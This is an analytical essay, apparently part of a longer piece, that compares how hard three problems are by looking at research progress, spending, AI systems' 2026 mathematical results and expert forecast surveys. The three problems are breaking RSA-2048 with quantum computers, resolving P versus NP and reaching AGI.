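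In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a quantum computer with 20 million physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week, with the same hardware assumptions. This more than twentyfold reduction in qubits came from better theory. He rearranged the arithmetic to use about 1,400 logical qubits instead of 6,200, which more than doubled the number of basic operations, and he packed idle qubits more densely.

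The 2026 estimates are lower still, but they make different assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses codes that store many logical qubits in one shared block, which takes far fewer physical qubits than giving each logical qubit its own grid. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses a type of qubit that rarely suffers bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, so the code can concentrate on the other kind, phase flips.

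| Published | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Flat grid, 0.1% errors | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | Flat grid, 0.1% errors | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| February 2026 | Links between distant qubits, 0.1% errors | Under 100,000 | A month |
| February 2026 | Links between distant qubits, 0.1% errors | 139,000 | A week |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits, 0.05% phase flips | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

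A design that needs fewer qubits isn't always closer to being built, because some of the difficulty has moved from the number of qubits to the connections between them. On Google's existing chips, the qubits form a flat grid and each connects to four neighbours. The Pinnacle design needs ten connections per qubit, some of them to distant qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) also objects that Pinnacle's error-correcting codes lack extensive simulations and efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors have occurred.

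Slow hardware also needs more qubits. Trapped ions make fewer errors than superconducting circuits, but a round of checks takes about a thousand times as long, so the Pinnacle design would need 12 million trapped-ion qubits to finish in a week. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) proposes a larger machine than the lowest estimates call for, because the codes that save the most qubits would probably make the calculation much slower.

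The machines are still much smaller than this. In December 2024 Google reported a chip with 105 physical qubits, nearly all of which went into a single logical qubit that failed about once in 700 rounds. Each addition of two rows and two columns made the logical qubit only about twice as reliable, whereas the rule of thumb assumes ten times. At that rate, a good enough logical qubit would take about 13,000 physical qubits instead of 1,500, so engineers need better qubits as well as more of them. In 2025 a team at Caltech held 6,100 atoms in place as qubits but hadn't yet made them compute together. Amazon's Ocelot chip of the same year had five cat qubits, and the October estimate requires about 4,500 times as many.

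Nobody can convert these ratios directly into years, because making a chip a thousand times larger brings new problems with wiring and cooling. But specialists can say what is missing and test each part separately. The size of the largest number factored by a quantum computer would be a much worse measure, because factoring demonstrations have hardly advanced since IBM researchers used Shor's method to factor 15 in 2001, although the hardware has improved greatly.

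Someone might also break RSA-2048 without such a machine. In early December 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that US security agencies and several large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new encryption because of recent advances in cryptography. He was waiting for more clarity before explaining the situation. If ordinary computers could factor large numbers quickly, the safety of RSA-2048 would no longer depend on the qubit count, but the quantum computer would be no easier to build.

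### What the barriers to P ≠ NP rule out

Complexity theorists know a lot about which methods can't prove that P ≠ NP. One old way to prove that no program can do something is to construct a problem on which every program gets at least one answer wrong, much as Legg constructed a sequence that contradicts every guess of a predictor. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that such arguments can't settle P versus NP on their own.

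An oracle is an imaginary black box that answers certain questions in one step. The old arguments work equally well no matter which oracle all computers are given, so if they settled whether P equals NP, the answer would be the same for every oracle. But P equals NP with some oracles and not with others, so these arguments can't settle the question.

Suppose the box may accept a secret password of *n* bits, and the problem is to find out whether such a password exists. Anyone who has the password can check it with a single question, so the problem is in NP. Without it, a program may have to try all 2ⁿ possibilities, so the problem is not in P. Now suppose instead that the box plays perfect chess on a board of any size. A computer with this box can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check, so P equals NP. This barrier is called *relativization*.

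Researchers then turned to circuits, fixed networks of simple logic gates. If some problem in NP needs circuits that grow faster than every fixed power of the input's length, then P ≠ NP. The usual strategy was to find a property that no function with a small circuit has, and show that the problem has it. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that a good share of all functions have the properties used in the known proofs, and that a computer can test for these properties efficiently from a table of a function's outputs.

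They called these *natural proofs*. A test for such a property would also break ciphers. A good cipher produces output that looks random but has a small circuit, so it would fail a test that truly random functions often pass. If secure ciphers of this kind exist, no natural proof can show that a problem in NP needs large circuits. Most people who believe P ≠ NP also believe that such ciphers exist.

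Around 1990, Fortnow and others got past relativization by turning logic into algebra. They replaced "*x* and *y*" with *x* × *y*, and "not *x*" with 1 − *x*, so that a logical formula became a polynomial. A computer can then try values such as 2 or 17 as well as 0 and 1, which reveals things about the formula that are hard to find using only true and false. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this isn't enough to settle P versus NP either. Even if the black boxes also answer algebraic questions, P equals NP with some of them and not with others, a barrier they called *algebrization*.

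Each barrier rules out a family of methods, which saves researchers years of wasted effort, but researchers still don't know how much work remains. In 2010 Ryan Williams found a proof that avoids all three barriers, but it concerns a restricted type of circuit and a class of problems thought to be much larger than NP.

Proven minimums on circuit size could serve as milestones toward proving P ≠ NP. For circuits built from any gates with two inputs, the best proven minimum number of gates for a specific problem on *n* input bits rose from about 3*n* in 1984 to 3.1*n* in 2022. Proving P ≠ NP this way requires a minimum that eventually exceeds *n*², *n*³ and every other fixed power of *n*. The slow progress so far is a poor guide to how far away a proof is, because mathematicians don't expect to reach one through such small improvements. More of them might bring a proof no closer, though a single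 new idea might be enough.

A few theorists have tried to plan a complete proof. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed an approach through algebraic geometry. Fortnow reported in 2009 that Mulmuley thought it would take about a hundred years, if it worked at all. In 2016 Peter Bürgisser and colleagues proved that one of the main methods in the plan cannot work. Because there is no scale for measuring progress, Aaronson and Fortnow can look at the same events and disagree about whether a proof is close.

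### Speed and spending

A problem may be moving fast because it has more people and money behind it, not because it is easier. Suppose a thousand workers dig one tunnel at ten metres a day, and ten workers dig another at one metre a day. The first tunnel advances ten times as fast, but each worker on the second digs ten times as far, so the second is probably going through softer rock.

Spending on the three problems differs by much more than that. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in American AI companies at $109 billion in 2024, while McKinsey put investment in quantum start-ups worldwide at about $2 billion. The quantum figure leaves out government programmes and the budgets of large companies such as Google and IBM, and much of the AI money goes on serving customers rather than on research towards AGI. Nobody seems to track spending on P versus NP. If 200 theorists worked on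 it full time at $200,000 a year each, it would cost $40 million a year, and few complexity theorists spend all their time on it.

AI also produces far more papers than complexity theory. NeurIPS, one of several large AI conferences, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025, while the main annual conference on complexity theory accepts a few dozen. Slow progress on P versus NP is therefore weaker evidence of its difficulty than it would be if thousands of people were working on it. More money would probably help less with P versus NP than with AI or quantum hardware, though, because until recently complexity theorists had little to spend it on.

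AI's inputs have also been growing quickly. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown roughly four- or fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, while METR's horizon has grown even faster. If companies could no longer afford such increases, progress would probably slow, even though AGI would be as hard as before.

Researchers disagree about how much of the recent acceleration comes from these inputs. METR found in an eleven-week investigation that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending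 and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Help from AI is also an input, and it costs money. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of it a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, which is more than most researchers earn. If a laboratory adds this to every researcher's budget and gets twice as much done, it has made faster progress, but partly by putting more effort into the same problem.

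## Open problems that AI systems have helped to solve

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, while people still disagreed about whether AGI existed. This could mean that those problems may have been easier than AGI. There is also a theoretical argument that open problems should stay hard for any machine, however capable it becomes.

### No program can settle every question

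In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every statement, whether it follows logically from given axioms. The same is true of the usual axioms of mathematics. Searching through every possible proof doesn't solve the problem, because the search may never end if no proof exists, and there is no general way to know in advance whether it will end.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) conclude that AI will not make open questions substantially easier to settle. They argue that finding proofs is hard for computers for essentially the same reason it is hard for people.

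But the theorem, like a proof of NP-completeness, is about the general problem, and special cases can be much easier, an objection that Dean and Naibo take seriously. In 1876 Édouard Lucas was able to show by hand that the 39-digit number 2¹²⁷ − 1 is prime, because numbers one less than a power of two have a special, quicker test. The questions that interest mathematicians may be easier or harder than arbitrary statements.

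The theorem has almost no bearing on any particular open question. If it prevented machines from answering such questions, it would presumably prevent people too, but people have answered thousands of them. At most, it is a reminder that some questions, perhaps including P versus NP, may have no answer that follows from the usual axioms.

Dean and Naibo also examined three earlier computer successes and found that all used refined brute-force search. In 2016, for example, a program showed that one cannot colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all share a colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, so a finite search was enough.

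The Riemann hypothesis concerns the positions of infinitely many points, the zeros of a certain function, so it can't be proved by checking cases. By 2021 mathematicians had confirmed by computer that trillions of these zeros fit the hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but any of the others could still have been an exception. AI systems now also produce proofs that don't rely on checking cases, so Dean and Naibo's description of what these systems can do is out of date, although the theorem behind their argument still holds.

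### Matrices, feuding guests and quantum proofs

The first results in computing were more modest. Multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers, is one of the most common tasks computers do. The schoolbook method needs eight multiplications for two-by-two tables, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. A four-by-four table can be treated as a two-by-two table of two-by-two tables, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

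In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4x4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), this was the first improvement of its kind on Strassen's method, which uses 49. In AlphaEvolve, language models repeatedly rewrite a program while another program scores each version and keeps the best. People chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. Anyone can check the result by multiplying out the formulas. Mathematicians soon published a version that avoids complex numbers, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025).

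Saving one multiplication in 49 is a small gain, but it grows when the method is nested, reaching about 19% for tables with about a million rows. For a table with *n* rows, the work grows as *n*³ with the schoolbook method, about *n*^2.807 with Strassen's and about *n*^2.792 with AlphaEvolve's. Other methods had already brought the exponent down to about 2.37, but they are far too slow for any table people use.

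*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered the best known exponent slightly further in August. The researchers had AlphaEvolve rewrite the program that searches for better exponents, then recalculated the answer in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors. In November OpenAI published a claimed proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. If the proof is correct, this one paper settles a problem on which researchers had made mostly small improvements for 57 years.

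AlphaEvolve has also helped to prove that some problems are hard. Suppose the host with the feuding guests has four tables and wants to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) shows that it is NP-hard to guarantee even 98.7% of the best possible number of separated pairs, down from the previous figure of 98.83%. The proof reduces another problem to this one using gadgets, small groups of guests whose feuds represent one condition of the other problem. AlphaEvolve found better gadgets. It couldn't optimize the final percentage directly, so the researchers told it what made a gadget promising and then worked out what could be proved with each one.

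In the same month, Scott Aaronson and Freek Witteveen published *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA* (2025). QMA is roughly the quantum version of NP, in which a quantum computer checks a proof and may occasionally make a mistake. They proved a limit on how far a standard technique can reduce the chance of rejecting a correct proof. Aaronson wrote on his blog that they got stuck on one step and asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for help. Its first answers were wrong, but it then suggested a formula that worked, and they checked it themselves.

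In each of these cases people already had a question and a plan, and the AI system supplied a missing piece.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

AI companies usually announce their successes and not their failures, so their announcements are poor evidence of how often AI systems succeed. Some announced successes also turn out to be false. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had found existing solutions in the literature.

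In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results by its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra, this time with proofs written in Lean. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its checker rejects a proof if a single step doesn't follow. This removes the need to trust the AI system, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the original problem. OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, but didn't disclose how many.

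*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested AI models on a list of conjectures fixed in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems there that were still unsolved. He chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included only conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and no internet access. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human help.

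Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

One of the five was a problem from 1931, when Erdős was 18, which he called "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is how small the largest of *n* whole numbers can be if every possible selection from them has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be made as small as desired if *n* is large enough. Its cheaper solution cost $405, too much to count in the official test.

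These 68 conjectures all looked hard to an expert, but their difficulty for Astra varied enormously. Astra solved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, one of which cost $47, while 172 attempts on 56 others all failed. In some of the failed attempts, Astra may have found a proof but been unable to write it in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an AI-generated solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean, because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

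In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. By the end of that month, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in that release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the solutions. That is a hundred times the roughly 0.17 solutions expected in three months at the rate of 1% a year that Hisano and Sornette fitted to older conjectures. Bloom's conjectures may differ from theirs, but hardly by enough to explain a hundredfold difference.

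### From Navier–Stokes to P versus NP

P versus NP is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. Until September 2026 mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture.

Another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys these equations always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that it can reach infinite speed. In the proof, a smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex tightens and spins ever faster. The Clay Mathematics Institute's statement of the problem allows such a force.

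OpenAI ran up to 10,000 copies of its model at once for about 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost of the computation at six to ten million dollars. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also had the model try the other five open Millennium Prize problems, including P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI announced a solution only to the Navier-Stokes problem.

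How much people contributed is in dispute. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked for nearly a year on closely related problems, and OpenAI started its own work after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. OpenAI denies that anyone at the company saw the mathematicians' work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

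Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he admits he doesn't yet fully understand. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean.

On the same day, Stanford's Ravi Vakil released a proof by Alessandro Masullo, who Vakil said had used no AI. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that people then used AI to check the proof and found possible mistakes.

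Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that resembles P ≠ NP. Suppose a host has ten guests and ten different chairs, and each guest will accept only some of the chairs. The host can make a table with a row for each guest and a column for each chair, and write 1 where the guest accepts the chair and 0 elsewhere. The number of ways to give every guest an acceptable chair is the *permanent* of the table. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*.

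Changing the plus to a minus gives *ad* − *bc*, the *determinant*. For a table with 13 rows and 13 columns, the permanent and the determinant are each sums of more than six billion products. A shortcut gives the determinant in under a thousand multiplications and divisions, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the new proofs show that no such shortcut exists that uses only addition and multiplication.

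This leaves P versus NP open. A method built from additions and multiplications has to give the right formula for all numbers, while an ordinary program only has to be right about strings of 0s and 1s and is not limited to those operations. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that nobody knows how to derive P ≠ NP from VP ≠ VNP.

*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) relays two reactions from *New Scientist* to the announced proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the result goes far beyond earlier mathematical techniques. Varun Kanade of Oxford says P versus NP will still need new mathematics.

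By early December these were the checks on the main claims:

| Claim | Announced in 2026 | Checks so far |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 8 September | Lean accepts the proof; mathematicians broadly agree that it is correct |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | October | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof; Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks |
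| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | No reported check by outsiders; a numerical certificate that the proof needs was unreleased in late November |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November | Both proofs are in Lean, and three independent checkers accept Anthropic's; no full check by mathematicians |
| Matrix multiplication exponent of 2.25 | 24 November | The main claims are in Lean |

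The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann hypothesis. The prize requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that it wrote the rules "in a pre-AI era", International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

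No AI company has published a proof that P equals NP or that it doesn't. The best public evidence of progress is the VP ≠ VNP result and the connections among several of the November results. According to Root.cz, many of them use one framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. A method that has solved several problems is more likely to solve another than a trick that worked once, so Aaronson's new optimism about P ≠ NP has some basis.

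Basu and Sabin report that he also wrote that he was "virtually certain" AI companies were holding back "bombshells" in cryptography. That may be true, but outsiders can't check unpublished results. No AI system has publicly broken any widely used encryption, including RSA-2048. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news summaries, Anthropic has announced that Claude found a new approach to problems behind quantum-resistant encryption, but that encryption is meant to replace RSA.

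### Research without an automatic check

AI systems have done much worse at research whose results no program can check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were given the questions behind unpublished AI research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

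Two cases are a small sample, and authors may be hard to please when somebody else answers their question. The models were also older than those behind the autumn's proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved none of Bloom's 68 conjectures, so its failure here doesn't show that a system can be excellent at mathematics and poor at research. METR's November results are better evidence for that, because its staff rejected designs that much more recent models produced for new tests.

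Astra solved about 3% of Bloom's conjectures at up to $300 an attempt, so each solution cost up to about $10,000. Lean rejected the failed attempts automatically, so nobody had to read them. Research papers have no such automatic check, so if 3% of an agent's papers were good, someone would have to read about thirty bad ones to find each good one.

Mathematicians also do more than prove given statements. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his work finding the right lemma to prove is often much harder than proving it. A correct proof also doesn't necessarily explain anything. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long, and the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that it "is not written for humans".

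### What the order of solution shows

The argument from the order of events is that AGI is harder than the Riemann hypothesis, because AI systems proved the hypothesis in 2026 and AGI doesn't exist yet.

The argument's second premise depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI arrived in September, as Jensen Huang claims, the same argument would make the Riemann hypothesis harder than AGI. If AGI means high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the argument still makes AGI the harder problem.

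Even if everyone agreed that AGI is still to come, the comparison would leave out most of the cost. The $405 cost of Astra's work on Erdős's problem of 1931 doesn't include the decades of research and billions of dollars that went into building Astra. That research and money also went towards AGI. Deep Blue's victory at chess came from a separate effort, but Claude and Astra can do far more than mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis may have been proved because machines had already become fairly general. In that case, the proof shows only that proving the hypothesis didn't require the abilities machines still lack.

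The problems that AI systems solve first are the ones that suit them. Each of the autumn's famous problems has an exact statement, and a computer can check a proposed proof. A company can therefore run 10,000 copies of a model and discard every proof that fails. Nobody can do that with AGI, because no program can check whether a proposed design has succeeded.

Luck and attention also affect the order in which problems are solved. One of Astra's ten results in August was a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settled an open question in algebra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that after OpenAI announced the result, other people got older models to prove it in an ordinary chat. The older models could apparently have done so earlier if somebody had asked.

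The order in which these problems were solved shows that a problem's fame and age are poor guides to how hard it is for a machine. The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old and perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, and one mathematician working with Claude solved it in about six weeks. Dozens of Erdős's problems are still open, though few people outside mathematics have heard of them. Specialists' estimates of how close a solution is seem more useful. According to the mathematician Martin Hairer, everyone agreed that Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved, and it was.

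P versus NP remains unsolved, but the failure of OpenAI's September run is weak evidence that it is especially hard. The same run also failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, which was solved about ten weeks later. P versus NP is also the kind of problem these systems are good at. If they keep improving and companies keep trying, another five years without a solution would be stronger evidence of its difficulty than the first 55 years were.

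## When experts expect each problem to be solved

Experts correctly expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved, so expert expectations about AGI, P versus NP and quantum computers may also be informative. Experts can consider things that base rates and benchmarks leave out, such as a colleague's promising idea.

The best-known surveys each cover one of the three problems, so a ranking has to combine different people's answers to different questions.

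### AI researchers on AGI

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) presents the latest survey, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives many of the details. In December 2024 AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and, after removing people it had invited by mistake, kept 1,580. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042.

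In the 2023 round, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged all the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year need not be one that any respondent named. For HLMI, which 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents forecast, it was 2047.

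In a similar-sounding question, 774 respondents forecast the year when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was 2116. The combined forecast in the 2024 round was 2098.

In 2016, the forecast date for HLMI was 2061, 45 years ahead. In 2024, it was 2042, only 18 years ahead. But an older poll had already given a date close to the 2024 forecast. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of an even chance between 2040 and 2050, and a short version of its results had appeared in 2014. That poll and the 2016 survey had different respondents and question wording, so the difference between their results may have little to do with experts changing their minds.

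Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked at least 264 experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) on its panel about AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

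The median answers imply an even chance of AGI by about 2057, rather than 2050, if one treats them as a single person's forecast and draws a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The 50% chance by 2050 applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100. That condition has an 80% chance of being met, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065.

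### Complexity theorists on P versus NP

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled theorists on P versus NP three times. His *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* compares the results, which he published in 2002, 2012 and 2019. In the 2002 poll, 62% of the 100 respondents expected the problem to be resolved before 2100, compared with 53% of 152 in 2012 and 66% of 124 in 2019.

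The rise to 66% amazed Gasarch, who saw little or no progress on the problem between the last two polls. A change in the poll's format may explain part of the rise. In the first two polls people could write whatever they liked, and 21 of the 100 respondents to the first said they didn't know. The third poll used an online form, and nobody gave that answer. Without the people who didn't know, the three figures become 78%, 56% and 68%, so theorists were less optimistic in the last poll than in the first.

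These percentages are shares of people, unlike the 80% for AGI. If every theorist thought a solution by 2090 was just slightly more likely than not, all of them might name a date before 2100, even though each saw a nearly even chance of being wrong. The median answer is easier to compare with the dates for AGI. If "never" is counted as a very late date and those who didn't know are left out, the median was around 2040 in the first poll, in the 2080s in the second and in the 2050s in the third.

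Some respondents doubted that their dates meant much. Peter Shor chose the 2050s but said he meant only that he didn't expect a solution before then, since nobody can see more than thirty years ahead. Clyde Kruskal kept his answer of 2036 from the first poll so that he could be wrong only once.

Fortnow wrote, "It's a Poisson distribution so I'll always say 50 years in the future." He assumed a constant yearly chance, as Hisano and Sornette did for mathematical conjectures. A 50% chance within 50 years is about 1.4% a year, close to their 1%. Under this assumption, the expected date gets a year later every year, whereas AI researchers' expected date for HLMI has been moving closer.

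The expected date also depends on whether P equals NP. In the 2019 poll, 88% of respondents thought that P does not equal NP, up from 61% in 2002. According to Gasarch, most people believe that if P equals NP, somebody could find a fast method tomorrow, while a proof that P does not equal NP is a long way off.

Gasarch tested these two beliefs against each other. He asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three respected theorists telling them that somebody had settled the question, but not which way, and asked which answer they would guess. Gasarch would have guessed P = NP, because he considers a proof of P ≠ NP so remote. But 72 of the 89 people who replied stayed with P ≠ NP. Several of them pointed out that all three theorists he had named believe P ≠ NP themselves, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that people think a proof is near.

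### Quantum specialists on RSA-2048

The Global Risk Institute in Canada has published an annual survey on quantum computers since 2019. For the 2025 edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts, who put the chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. The chance therefore reaches 50% sometime between about 2035 and 2040.

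Each expert chose a band of probabilities. The lower figure in each pair is calculated from the bottom of every expert's band, and the higher figure from the top. If all 26 experts had agreed on the middle band, which runs from 30% to 70%, the result would have been "30% to 70%". The experts actually disagreed much more than "28% to 49%" suggests. PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a commentary by the security consultant Marin Ivezic, reports that six of them put the ten-year chance above 70%, while seven put it no higher than 5%.

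The survey counts only a machine that can factor an RSA-2048 number in under 24 hours. Several of the recent designs that need relatively few qubits would take days or even a month. A machine built to one of those designs would not count, so RSA-2048 could be broken before the date the experts gave.

### The order by date

| Event | Survey | Who answered | Result | Even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
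| A quantum computer factors an RSA-2048 number in under 24 hours | Mosca and Piani, 2025 | 26 quantum specialists | 28–49% within ten years, 51–70% within fifteen | 2035 to 2040 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply (HLMI) | AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers, 1,580 in the whole survey | 50% by 2042 | 2042 |
| Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | The experts on its panel | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2050 | About 2057 |
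| Somebody resolves P versus NP | Gasarch, 2019 | 124 people, mostly theorists | 66% expected it before 2100 | 2050s (middle answer) |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers, 1,580 in the whole survey | 50% by 2098 | 2098 |

If a later expected date meant a harder problem, the quantum computer would be the easiest of the three, and the order of the other two would depend on how the AGI question is worded. Experts expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) before a solution to P versus NP, but they expect the automation of every occupation about forty years after that solution. When asked the Forecasting Research Institute's question, they expect AGI in the same decade as a solution to P versus NP.

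### Famous mathematics problems compared with HLMI

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues allows a more direct comparison. Besides forecasting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), respondents forecast when 39 specific tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do the task within a year if it chose to. One task was solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined forecast for this task was a 50% chance within 27 years, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks, compared with 24 years for HLMI.

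AI researchers therefore expected famous open problems to be slightly harder for machines than everything human workers do. This fits the containment argument quite well, since building the general machine would take 24 years and running it until it solved such a problem would take about three more. P versus NP would presumably take even longer, because a machine could meet the description by solving an easier Millennium problem.

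But a gap of three years is too small to support a strong conclusion. Each respondent forecast only four of the 39 tasks, so about 250 people answered the question about mathematics. If the survey assigned its questions independently, only about 150 of them also answered the one about HLMI. The two dates are therefore averages of forecasts from mostly different people, whose opinions varied widely. The mathematics question also covers only machines, while Gasarch's poll allows for people settling P versus NP without them.

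The order has turned out to be the reverse of what the researchers expected. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than three years after the survey, and Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. HLMI, which includes physical work, has not been achieved. One early success doesn't refute a forecast of a 50% chance within 27 years, but the researchers also expected several related tasks to take longer than they did.

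Survey respondents expected machines to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, and to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22. AI systems can now prove theorems of that kind, while robots still can't do household chores reliably. Respondents also named an occupation they thought likely to be among the last that machines could take over. The most popular category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56.

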